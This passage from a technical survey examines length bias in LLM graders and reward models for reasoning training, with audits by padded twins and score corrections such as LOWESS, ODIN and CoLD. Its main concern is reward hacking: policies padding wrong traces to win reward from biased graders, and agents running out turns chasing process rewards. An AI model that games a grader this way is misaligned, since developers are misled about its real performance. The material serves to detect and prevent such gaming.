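The padding helps the wrong output when λ is 1 and hurts it when λ is 0. Han and colleagues state two conditions that together rule out this exploitation. First, a correct output must always have a higher total advantage than a wrong one, which holds if λ is below the average length of correct outputs divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in their runs. Second, a wrong output must not gain by extending its sound beginning, which requires λA⁺ ≤ b. Since b was only about 0.05, they set λ to 0.

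The argument assumes that b is positive. When b is negative, the tokens before a mistake have a positive advantage even when λ is 0, although the group as a whole then pushes toward shorter outputs. The conditions also don't cover padding in correct traces, where every token gets the same positive advantage and the judge is instructed to ignore verbosity.

Cliff counts an entire trace as wrong if it hits the length limit. Otherwise, a trace that rambled without an error until it was cut off would be treated as having a very long sound beginning.

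In tests on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the setting had the predicted effect:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Even the safest setting produced longer outputs than GRPO. This agrees with the theory, since not penalizing the correct beginnings of wrong outputs weakens the pressure to shorten them. If mistakes come halfway through on average, Cliff with λ at 0 lengthens outputs whenever the correct ones are more than half as long as the wrong ones, whereas GRPO does so only when the correct ones are longer. The higher accuracy suggests that much of the extra text was useful, but nobody measured how much of it was padding.

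Cliff also depends on finding the first mistake. On 100 human-checked solutions, with a correct reference solution in the prompt, an unnamed frontier model placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 sentences from where people had placed it. Two open models were off by 3.3 and 3.8 sentences.

### Fading out the process reward

A developer can also use process rewards early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with agents that edit film trailers. An LLM judge scored each turn (one request to the model, which may call several tools) as +1, 0 or −1. Another model or a fixed rule scored the finished edit.

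A 9-billion-parameter model was trained for 50 updates in three ways. One run used only the outcome reward. Another added the process reward with a constant weight of 0.5. In the third, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then fell along a cubic curve to 0.06 at update 25 and zero at update 30.

| | Outcome only | Constant process reward | Faded process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
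| Attempts cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 45 | 82 | 57 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |

With the constant weight, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Fading out the process reward prevented most of this. The run with fading also did best on the longest task, in which the agent edits sound and transitions. It scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 for the outcome reward alone.

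Adding up scores can't explain the extra turns, because the training compared each turn's score only with scores at the same point in other attempts at the same task and didn't add the scores of later turns. The scoring instructions may have contributed. A turn that uncovered new information could get +1, while routine file operations and honest status updates got 0, so finishing could seem worse than inspecting another clip. The judge couldn't see the agent's separate reasoning text, so it can't have directly rewarded the length of that text.

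The faded run wrote the most reasoning per turn and had the best overall score, so a limit on reasoning length might have cut useful reasoning. Its lead over the outcome-only run is less certain than it looks in the table, because Zhao and colleagues report one training run per method and chose when to fade the reward after seeing the constant-weight run go wrong. The fall in unfinished attempts from 44.1% to 6.2% is much harder to attribute to chance.

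## Testing a grader for length bias before training

Cheng and colleagues did not learn that their grader tolerated repetition until a training run collapsed. A developer can find some of these weaknesses earlier, and without the expense of a training run, by doing a paired audit. The developer makes a longer or shorter version of each trace with the same content, then checks whether the grader consistently scores the two versions differently.

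### Making the twins

The audit needs a few hundred traces from the policy or a stronger model, both right and wrong, on questions with known answers. Right traces show whether the grader withholds reward from long solutions, and wrong ones show whether padding makes it accept errors. If the grader will assess the reasoning as well as the answer, someone also has to check the steps.

The table shows the versions of a wrong solution to the train-ticket problem. The solution miscalculates 3 × 14 as 44 and therefore gets an answer of 6.

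| Version | Example of the change | What a fair grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Writes "Three tickets cost 44 euros" twice | Gives the same score |
| Verbose restatement | Adds "In other words, the price of all three tickets together is 44 euros" | Gives the same score |
| Needless checking | Adds "Let me check that. Yes, it is 44 euros" | Gives the same score |
| Compression | Shortens the trace to "3 × 14 = 44, 50 − 44 = 6" | Gives the same score |
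| Rewording at the same length | Writes "At 14 euros each, three tickets come to 44 euros" | Gives the same score |
| Truncation (best made from right traces) | Deletes the line with the subtraction but keeps the answer | Gives a lower score if it grades the reasoning |

It helps to test each kind of padding separately. *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of judges on corrupted reasoning steps, found that the steps o4-mini wrongly accepted used procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" unusually often, while the errors it caught tended to be in steps with concrete mathematics. Procedural padding might therefore hide an error better than plain repetition does. Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because no list of paddings covers everything a policy might try in training.

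Needless checking is the hardest kind of padding to write, because a real check is valid reasoning. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, paired shorter traces with longer ones that followed the same plan, and classified the extra text. Checking was more common when the longer trace did better than when it did worse, at least for the reasoning models, but restatement and elaboration were not. The padded twin should therefore either announce a check without doing it or redo one that the original trace already contains.

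The reworded version shows how much rewriting alone changes the score. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite wrong answers to bring out various biases in seven small judges. The judges' error rates rose by 6.9 percentage points on average and by 11.1 in mathematics, and the team reports that added length wasn't the cause. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a process reward model. If the padded and reworded versions both gain 5 points, the increase probably has nothing to do with length.

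Truncation tests whether the grader notices missing content at all. If it gives a complete trace and one with a missing step the same score, it may not be following the steps, and its indifference to padding is then no great comfort. The final answer has to stay in place, or the grader can reject the truncated trace for that reason alone. (A grader asked only whether the answer is right has no reason to prefer the complete trace.)

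A grader that fails this control may just need a better prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six vision-language models on flawed reasoning about images, and omitted steps were the hardest errors for them to detect. The models caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error. They wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains with either prompt. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains.

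### Confirming that only the length changed

A program can confirm that a trace and its longer twin give the same final answer. Checking the steps takes more work, especially in wrong traces, where a model asked to expand "3 × 14 = 44" may quietly correct it to 42. The grader would then be right to score the longer twin higher.

For arithmetic, Wang and Reid extracted every calculation from a trace, along with the earlier results it used. Two traces matched if they contained the same calculations with the same values and dependencies. Where calculations can't be extracted this way, another model can compare the two traces, but a person should read a sample of its verdicts. On 5,562 pairs of grade-school solutions, Wang and Reid's local judge agreed with Claude Sonnet in 88% of cases, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.59.

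The developer should also measure the length of each twin. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 answers, but 16 of the results were shorter than the originals. The first analysis inferred which answer was longer from its position in the prompt, which distorted the figures. Soumik corrected them by comparing the texts' actual lengths.

The short and long versions also have to match in formatting. In the same study, four of five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, while two human annotators preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted answer every time. If an expansion adds bullet points, the test could therefore show a large effect that has little to do with length.

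Even a well-matched rewrite may not resemble anything the policy would write. Wang and Reid tested 335 verbose rewrites, and the target model would have chosen a different first token in every case. Their alternative is to sample the policy many times on one question and pick two traces that follow the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For an audit, the traces must also be either both right or both wrong. Sampled pairs are closer to what the grader will see in training, but the developer has less control over their content, so a careful audit would use both sampled and rewritten pairs.

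### Scoring the pairs

A grader that scores one output at a time should receive each version in a separate call. If the grader compares two outputs, it should receive each pair in both orders, because it may favor whichever comes first.

A grader with a low average preference for one position can still change many verdicts when the order is swapped, so each pair should be tested in both orders. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small Qwen judge compared English replies with degraded copies. It picked the better reply only 7 percentage points more often when that reply came first, but its verdict changed with the order for 37% of the pairs.

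Soumik counts such disagreements as ties. On a set of questions that each had one clearly better answer, this rule lowered accuracy for all five judges because it discarded correct verdicts. The rule does less harm in a padding audit, where a fair grader should return a tie.

The results for right and wrong traces have to stay separate. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs. On a test with only flawed proofs, it could have looked like a suitably strict grader. The prompt can cause the same problem. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find errors led small models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

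### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has 100 wrong traces and 100 right ones, and pads each by restating its steps. The grader returns accept or reject.

| | Accepted as written | Accepted once padded | Changed to accept | Changed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong traces | 20 | 35 | 18 | 3 |
| 100 right traces | 90 | 92 | 4 | 2 |

On wrong traces the length bias is +15 percentage points. To see whether this could be chance, look only at the 21 verdicts that changed. If padding had no systematic effect, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 3 or fewer changes to reject among 21 is

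(1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) / 2²¹ ≈ 0.00074

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 such changes. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p of about 0.0015. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from 6 to 24 points. Comparing 20% with 35% as if they came from two unrelated sets of traces would give a weaker p of about 0.02, because it ignores the pairing.

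The same test on the correct traces gives a p of about 0.69, which is no sign of an effect. But padding leads the grader to accept more wrong traces, so a policy trained against it could earn more reward by padding its wrong traces.

A developer who tries three kinds of padding on both right and wrong traces runs six tests, and one could easily look significant by chance. The Holm correction, which Soumik uses, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008, and the result above meets that threshold. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from traces of the same question are not. The developer can use one trace per question or, like Wang and Reid, estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

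Counting changes in only one direction can exaggerate a bias. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited pairs of chat replies to favor the worse one on superficial features, including length. Across all the features, one Skywork reward model turned 288 correct verdicts into wrong ones (11.4% of those it had got right). But it also turned 243 wrong verdicts into correct ones (McNemar's test, p = 0.056), so most of the changes did not come from a systematic pull toward the worse reply.

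A test on 100 traces can reveal a 15-point bias but can't rule out a small one. If 10% of verdicts change for any reason, the developer needs about 2,000 wrong traces for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 2 points. Numerical scores require far fewer traces. If each score has a random scatter of 0.05, about 100 pairs give the same chance of detecting a bias of 0.02, which gave padding a steady advantage in the earlier GRPO example. It therefore makes sense to record the raw scores even if training will use only accept or reject.

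### Why the raw correlation misleads

The developer could correlate length with acceptance without making any twins. Suppose the 200 original traces in the invented example divide as follows, where a long trace is one longer than the median.

| | Short traces accepted | Long traces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 of 70 (89%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Wrong | 3 of 30 (10%) | 17 of 70 (24%) |
| All | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

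The correlation between being long and being accepted is −0.20, even though the grader accepts long traces more often than short ones among both the right traces and the wrong ones. As before, the sign is misleading because most of the long traces are wrong. The comparison within each row doesn't prove length bias either, since the long wrong traces might contain subtler mistakes. Only the padded twins can show whether the grader favors length itself, because they are longer but kept the same mistakes.

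Wang and Reid found a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness in real traces sampled from Qwen3-4B, but it disappeared when they compared traces that followed the same plan. When two traces followed the same plan, the longer one was only about half a point less accurate on 500 competition-style problems, averaged over 13 independently trained reasoning models.

A positive correlation is also hard to interpret. *MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) asked vision-language models to explain links between distantly related things, such as an armadillo and Kevlar, which both protect. The explanations are open-ended reasoning but much shorter than a reasoning model's traces. The correlation between length and score was 0.376 when the judges gave one overall mark and 0.291 when they scored each step.

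The team interprets these figures as minimal bias. Length would account for about 14% of the variation in the overall marks and 8% in the step-based ones. But the calculation left out short answers with a mark of 1, which probably lowered the correlation. On the other hand, the marking scheme rewards completeness and insight, so some of the correlation may exist because longer answers are better.

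The step-based score also rises as steps are added, as summed step scores usually do. It multiplies the quality of step t by 0.9 to the power t and adds up the results. The team intended the discount to favor efficient reasoning, but two steps of quality 0.8 score 1.37, and four score 2.48. Comparing a trace with a twin that has two redundant steps would reveal this problem, even if the score has a low correlation with length in words.

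### Paired tests on chat replies

Soumik's comparison is the clearest paired test of general-purpose judges, though it used short answers and not reasoning traces. The questions covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. The original answers averaged 64 words, and the expanded versions averaged 178 words but added no new facts. The preference score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a judge with no length bias scores about zero. The last column comes from 25 other pairs, in which Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length.

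| Judge | Preference for longer text | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, Llama's score means it chose the longer text 22 more times than the shorter one, which is unlikely to be chance. Claude chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one, so its apparent preference for shorter text may not be real. The truncation control can't distinguish these judges, because one that prefers longer text regardless of content will also choose the complete answer. It does show that Claude and GPT-4o weren't ignoring content. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores differ so much that a developer can't assume even the direction of a newer model's bias.

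Zhou and colleagues found similar variety among 18 judges when they shortened the better reply and lengthened the worse one in 291 pairs of chat replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 11% of its correct verdicts, Qwen3-8B 41% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 66%. A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to how often it reversed correct verdicts. The most accurate judge on the original pairs, o4-mini, scored 89% but reversed 30% of its correct verdicts.

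Those two studies asked judges to compare replies, whereas training often uses a separate score for each output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested this second kind of scoring on 50 questions. GPT-4o gave the plain answers an average of 9.12 out of 10 and the verbose ones 8.78. They had kept a verbose answer only if a GPT-4o judge had already given it at least 9. This filter removed the verbose answers that the judge disliked most, so the true penalty for verbosity may be larger.

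### Paired tests on reasoning

The best evidence on reasoning comes from short mathematics solutions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models on grade-school problems. Each problem had a correct solution, a wrong one of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477. The study measured how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, with and without padding.

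An older grader based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually preferred the correct one once it was padded. The same padding made several newer graders more likely to prefer the wrong solution. Their developers had chosen training data that discouraged a preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions, so any mistakes it introduced could partly explain why the newer graders penalized them.

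This agrees with the experiment by Tu and colleagues, in which most judges marked traces down for irrelevant sentences. *CoLD* padded individual steps and found the opposite for process reward models. Neither Fein's team nor Tu's padded wrong solutions separately to see whether more of them would pass. KC defines a test that adds redundant steps to an agent's record of actions, but reports no results from it. Developers who want to know how a grader treats a padded wrong trace of 10,000 tokens will probably have to test it themselves.

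### When the grader reasons first

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested whether a grader is less swayed by padding when it reasons before its verdict. They used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for graders, and had another model lengthen only the worse answer in each pair. Consistency, their measure of how well the verdicts held up, averaged 74% without reasoning and 83% with it.

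With reasoning, the judge's consistency rose from 59% to 72% on difficult chat replies and from 88% to 95% on reasoning problems, where the answers are mostly short solutions in mathematics and code. But reasoning also made the judge much more accurate on unpadded pairs, so the improvement may reflect better judgment in general. The test also lengthened only the worse answer, so a judge that marked down all long text would have looked perfectly robust.

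Soumik's results suggest the opposite. The standard prompt already asked for some reasoning with the verdict, and another prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Step-by-step analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

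The more elaborate prompts didn't reduce any judge's preference for longer text, and GPT-4o, which had been neutral, came to clearly prefer it. Soumik suggests that these prompts may have made the longer answers seem more thorough. The same step-by-step prompt raised Claude's agreement with human raters from 58% to 65% on ordinary chat comparisons, so a change that makes a grader more accurate can evidently also make it more biased toward length.

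Zhou and colleagues' results for length bias don't support their overall conclusion that reasoning reduces bias. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reversed 30% and 22% of their correct verdicts, while Kimi-K2, which has no separate reasoning phase, reversed 13%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning increases length bias either. The safest course is to audit the grader with the prompt and reasoning settings it will use in training.

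### Finding errors as traces grow

A grader could also accept padded wrong traces because it fails to find the error among the extra text. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judge's bias from its lack of ability. The distinction helps when choosing a remedy, but the policy gets the same reward for padding in either case.

Graders seem to miss more errors in long traces. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people mark the sections with errors in 1,236 traces, which averaged about 4,400 tokens. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored only 40.8% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged sections that did contain errors. Prompted models did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on shorter ones. Process reward models were steadier across lengths but scored lower overall. These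 graders are now old, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon, reports that single judges, even frontier models, still do poorly at finding defects in long traces. A panel of open models that discussed their verdicts did significantly better, at 8% to 16% of the cost.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar decline with agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the agents' records, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy at judging individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points. Part of the larger drop is expected because a longer record has more places where the first error could be. Gemini's accuracy fell much less with its reasoning phase switched on. Reasoning may therefore help a grader follow a long trace, even if it doesn't remove a preference for length.

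None of these comparisons holds the error fixed, and long traces usually come from harder problems, whose mistakes are harder to spot at any length. A developer can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by padding one wrong trace to two, four and eight times its length without changing the faulty step. If the grader's acceptance rate rises with each doubling, the extra text is responsible. Placing the padding before the error in one set of copies and after it in another would show whether the error's position matters too. The longest copies should be as long as the traces the policy is likely to produce by the end of training. In *Reasoning Jury*, traces from one of the models averaged about 13,000 tokens, roughly 20 times the length of the padded solutions that Fein and colleagues used.

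## Correcting a grader's score for length

When an audit finds that a grader overrates padded traces, the developer can replace the grader, retrain it, or keep it and adjust its scores. Most adjustment methods come from 2024 work on chat models. They generally assume that good and bad replies are about the same length on average, which is a poor assumption for reasoning traces because incorrect traces tend to be longer.

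The developer also has to know the direction of the bias. Several of the newer graders that Fein and colleagues tested gave padded solutions lower scores, so subtracting points for length would make their bias worse.

### A fixed penalty per token

The simplest correction deducts the same amount for every token:

corrected score = score − penalty × length

The table applies a penalty of 0.0002 per token to two pairs of traces.

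| Trace | Tokens | Score | Deduction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 400 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Padded, correct | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Short, wrong | 300 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Long, correct | 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The penalty corrects the ranking of the first pair, in which the grader had scored the padded trace higher. In the second pair, the grader's scores had ranked the traces correctly by a wide margin, and the penalty reverses that ranking. Any penalty between about 0.00013 and 0.00019 would rank both pairs correctly, but it would fail on longer traces. At 0.00015, a correct trace of 10,000 tokens with a score of 0.95 drops to −0.55, below a 300-token trace that the grader scored zero.

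A length penalty that suits one grader may not suit another. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) deducted 0.001 per character from the scores of several chat reward models and used each model to rank 184 chatbots. For one model, the ranking's correlation with a standard leaderboard fell from 0.89 to 0.72. For another, the penalty had almost no effect because that model's scores were on a much larger scale.

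GRPO can amplify a small length penalty just as it amplifies a small bias. If a grader accepts all sixteen outputs in a group, the penalty alone determines their advantages, and the policy learns from that group only to write shorter outputs.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is very sensitive to length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model had a win rate against its own ordinary replies of 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

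One remedy is to match replies by length, as AdapAlpaca does. Dubois and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal:

probability of winning = logistic(model + a × tanh(d) + instruction)

The first term represents the model's quality, and the last represents how well it does on instructions of the given difficulty. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two replies divided by its standard deviation, and a is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

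Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 and the length term is +0.6. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.4), or 60%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model was winning only because it wrote more.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. The correlation of the model rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous replies, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models that improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

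This method can't directly supply rewards for training because it estimates a win rate for a whole model and, as Huang and colleagues point out, requires knowing which model wrote each reply. But one of the tests that Dubois and colleagues ran on it is relevant to any length correction. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 replies down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. The regression attributed the losses to the replies' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

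A policy could learn the same trick in training. If a correction penalizes wrong answers less when their traces are short, the policy can get more reward by ending its reasoning early on questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues treat a score as the sum of the output's true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from outputs that the grader has already scored:

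corrected score = score − typical score of outputs of similar length

LOWESS, a standard smoothing method, estimates the typical score for each output's length. For each output, it takes the outputs closest in length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line to their scores. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The resulting curve can bend, so the method doesn't assume that each additional token changes the score by the same amount. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor and requires no new labels.

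Huang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench with 33 reward models. The average strength of the correlation between score and length dropped from 0.29 to 0.02, and accuracy rose by 2.9 points, compared with a little over 2 for the fixed penalty. But in this benchmark the shorter of the two replies is the right choice 60% of the time overall, and about 90% of the time on the hardest chat questions. Accuracy was also highest when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which should have been too much. So part of the gain probably came from favoring short replies, which happened to suit the benchmark.

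They also used the corrected scores in training. For each of 60,000 prompts, a chat model wrote five replies, and the model then learned to prefer the reply with the highest score to the one with the lowest. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with one of the two graders:

| Scores used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
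| None (before training) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| With fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| With local regression | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

The fixed penalty did nearly as well as the regression. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because replies from one model to one prompt rarely differ much in length. In about 80% of the pairs, the two replies were within 600 characters of each other, whereas two reasoning traces on the same problem can differ by thousands of tokens.

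### Why the slope should come from padded twins

Local regression works only if true quality is unrelated to length. This assumption is doubtful even in chat. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which describes a similar correction, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed replies for good reason. With reasoning traces, a correction based on this assumption can make an unbiased grader biased.

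In the earlier example, a perfect grader averaged 0.7 on short traces and 0.4 on long ones because a larger share of the short ones were correct. The regression treats that difference as a bias against length and corrects for it.

| Trace | Perfect score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Right, long | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
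| Wrong, long | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Long traces now score 0.3 more than short ones of the same correctness, so the correction has given a perfect grader a length bias of +0.3. If the grader had started with a bias of +0.1, the corrected scores would have been the same. The regression removes the grader's real bias but replaces it with a larger one that comes from the data.

The fitted curve also depends on which questions are in the data. Hard questions produce longer traces and lower scores, so a curve fitted to all questions together partly reflects difficulty, whereas GRPO compares only outputs on the same question, which share the same difficulty. Fein and colleagues note that in best-of-N selection, a correction that removes the overall correlation between length and score may not remove the length bias among answers to a single question. The curve will also shift as the policy improves,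 even if the grader stays the same.

The padded twins from an audit avoid these problems because each pair has the same question, content and correctness. Suppose the padding adds 600 tokens to each trace and raises the score by 0.03 on average. The slope is then 0.03 / 600, or 0.00005 per token, a quarter of the penalty in the worked example. With this smaller penalty, the correct 3,000-token trace scores 0.80 and the wrong 300-token one scores 0.435. The padded 1,000-token trace still scores higher than the plain one, 0.73 to 0.68. Length explains only 0.03 of the original 0.08 gap between those two, so the grader must also be responding to something else, perhaps the wording. A length correction shouldn't try to remove that part of the gap.

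Rewriting can itself distort the slope, for instance if the model that adds the padding also tidies the text. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. Applied to length, their method has a model pad a trace and then trim the padded version back. The developer compares these two rewrites and ignores the original, so any tidying should affect both and cancel out. This assumes that the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of length. Neither is certain here. For example, a model may well add headings when it expands a text and remove them when it shortens it.

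A single slope may also be too crude. In the invented audit, padding raised the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points for wrong traces but only 2 for right ones. The ideal correction would be large for wrong traces and close to zero for right ones, but to apply it, a developer would have to know which traces were wrong without using the grader. A slope averaged over both would penalize long correct traces, and padding would still raise the acceptance rate of wrong ones. It is probably better then to improve the grader's ability to find errors than to adjust its scores.

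### Building the correction into the grader

Developers can try to keep length from affecting a grader's score when they train it. The obvious way is to balance the training data so that the longer reply wins half the time, but Singhal and colleagues found that on one dataset, scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing. Few of the changes they tried both reduced the correlation and kept the grader accurate.

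*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a chat reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The model is trained so that their sum predicts which reply people preferred. Further terms in the loss push the quality output's correlation with length toward zero and the length output's toward one, and keep the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. The length output therefore captures whatever length contributes to people's preferences. The developer then discards it and trains the policy on the quality output.

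In their test data, people had preferred the longer reply in 66% of pairs.

| Grader | Accuracy when the longer reply was preferred | Accuracy when the shorter reply was preferred | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

The correlation with length almost vanished, and overall accuracy fell by one point. But when people preferred the shorter reply, the new grader still agreed with them less than half the time. A score can therefore be uncorrelated with length and still be wrong mostly in one direction. At similar reply lengths, policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with a per-token penalty, both with GPT-4 as the judge and in a study with eight students.

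The idea of a separate length output carries over to reasoning better than the requirement of zero correlation between score and length. If wrong traces are longer, an accurate score should correlate negatively with length, and forcing the correlation to zero would make the grader less accurate. Requiring zero correlation separately among right traces and among wrong traces would make more sense.

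Fein and colleagues found a way to correct a scalar reward model without retraining it. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each padded correct solution and each concise one. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with verbosity. Before the last layer computes a score, they remove the part of the internal state that lies along that direction:

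corrected state = h − (p · h) p

where h is the internal state and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the grader likes or dislikes padding. It narrowed the gap both for the older grader that had rewarded padding and for newer ones that had penalized it, without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. It needs access to the grader's internals, which rules out judges that a developer can only reach through an API. The direction also came from correct solutions alone, so it may miss part of what padding does to a wrong one.

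### CoLD and the scores of reasoning steps

*CoLD* (July 2025) applies several of these ideas to process reward models. It addresses how a step's length affects its score, whereas Clip and Delta address the number of steps.

The researchers lengthened the steps of existing mathematical solutions by either writing each step twice or having a DeepSeek model reword it at greater length without changing its meaning. In one example, which converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the duplicated version repeats the calculation of r = 3. The process reward model consistently gave the longer steps higher scores.

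The paper describes the problem with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

- step → correctness → score
- step → length → score
- other features, such as fluency → score

Only the first path should matter. Nobody can directly observe how every step would have scored at another length, so the paper gives three ways to approximate the correction. In the formulas, r is a step's original score.

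**Length penalty.** This is the fixed deduction again, applied to each step, where ℓ is the step's length in tokens:

corrected score = r − αℓ

**Bias estimator.** A separate model predicts the part of the score that is due to length, b, and the developer subtracts it:

corrected score = r − λb

The estimator's training minimizes

w × (ρ_wrong² + ρ_right²) + classification loss

where ρ_wrong is the correlation between the corrected score and length among wrong steps, ρ_right is the same among right steps, and w is a weight. Treating right and wrong steps separately avoids the mistake of blaming the grader because wrong steps happen to be longer. The classification loss keeps the corrected score from losing its ability to tell right from wrong.

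**Joint training.** The process reward model and the estimator learn together. The loss pushes the process reward model's correlation with length toward zero and the estimator's correlation away from zero. Random noise in the estimator's input discourages it from learning what the step means. The final score is

corrected score = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b)

where σ squeezes b into the range from 0 to 1 and c sets the strength of the correction. Unlike the estimator on its own, this version calculates its correlations over all steps together, so it gives up the separation of right from wrong.

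The formula simplifies to (r − c) × σ(b), which makes the role of c easier to see. Suppose that r lies between 0 and 1 and that σ(b) is 0.5 for a short step and 0.9 for a long one. With c at 1.1, a good step with r = 0.9 gets −0.10 if it is short and −0.18 if it is long. A poor step with r = 0.2 gets −0.45 if short and −0.81 if long, so length lowers its score much more. With c at 0.7, the good step gets 0.10 if short and 0.18 if long, so length raises its score. The researchers found that a c of 1.1 worked best for solutions from Llama-3-70B and 0.7 for those from a smaller model.

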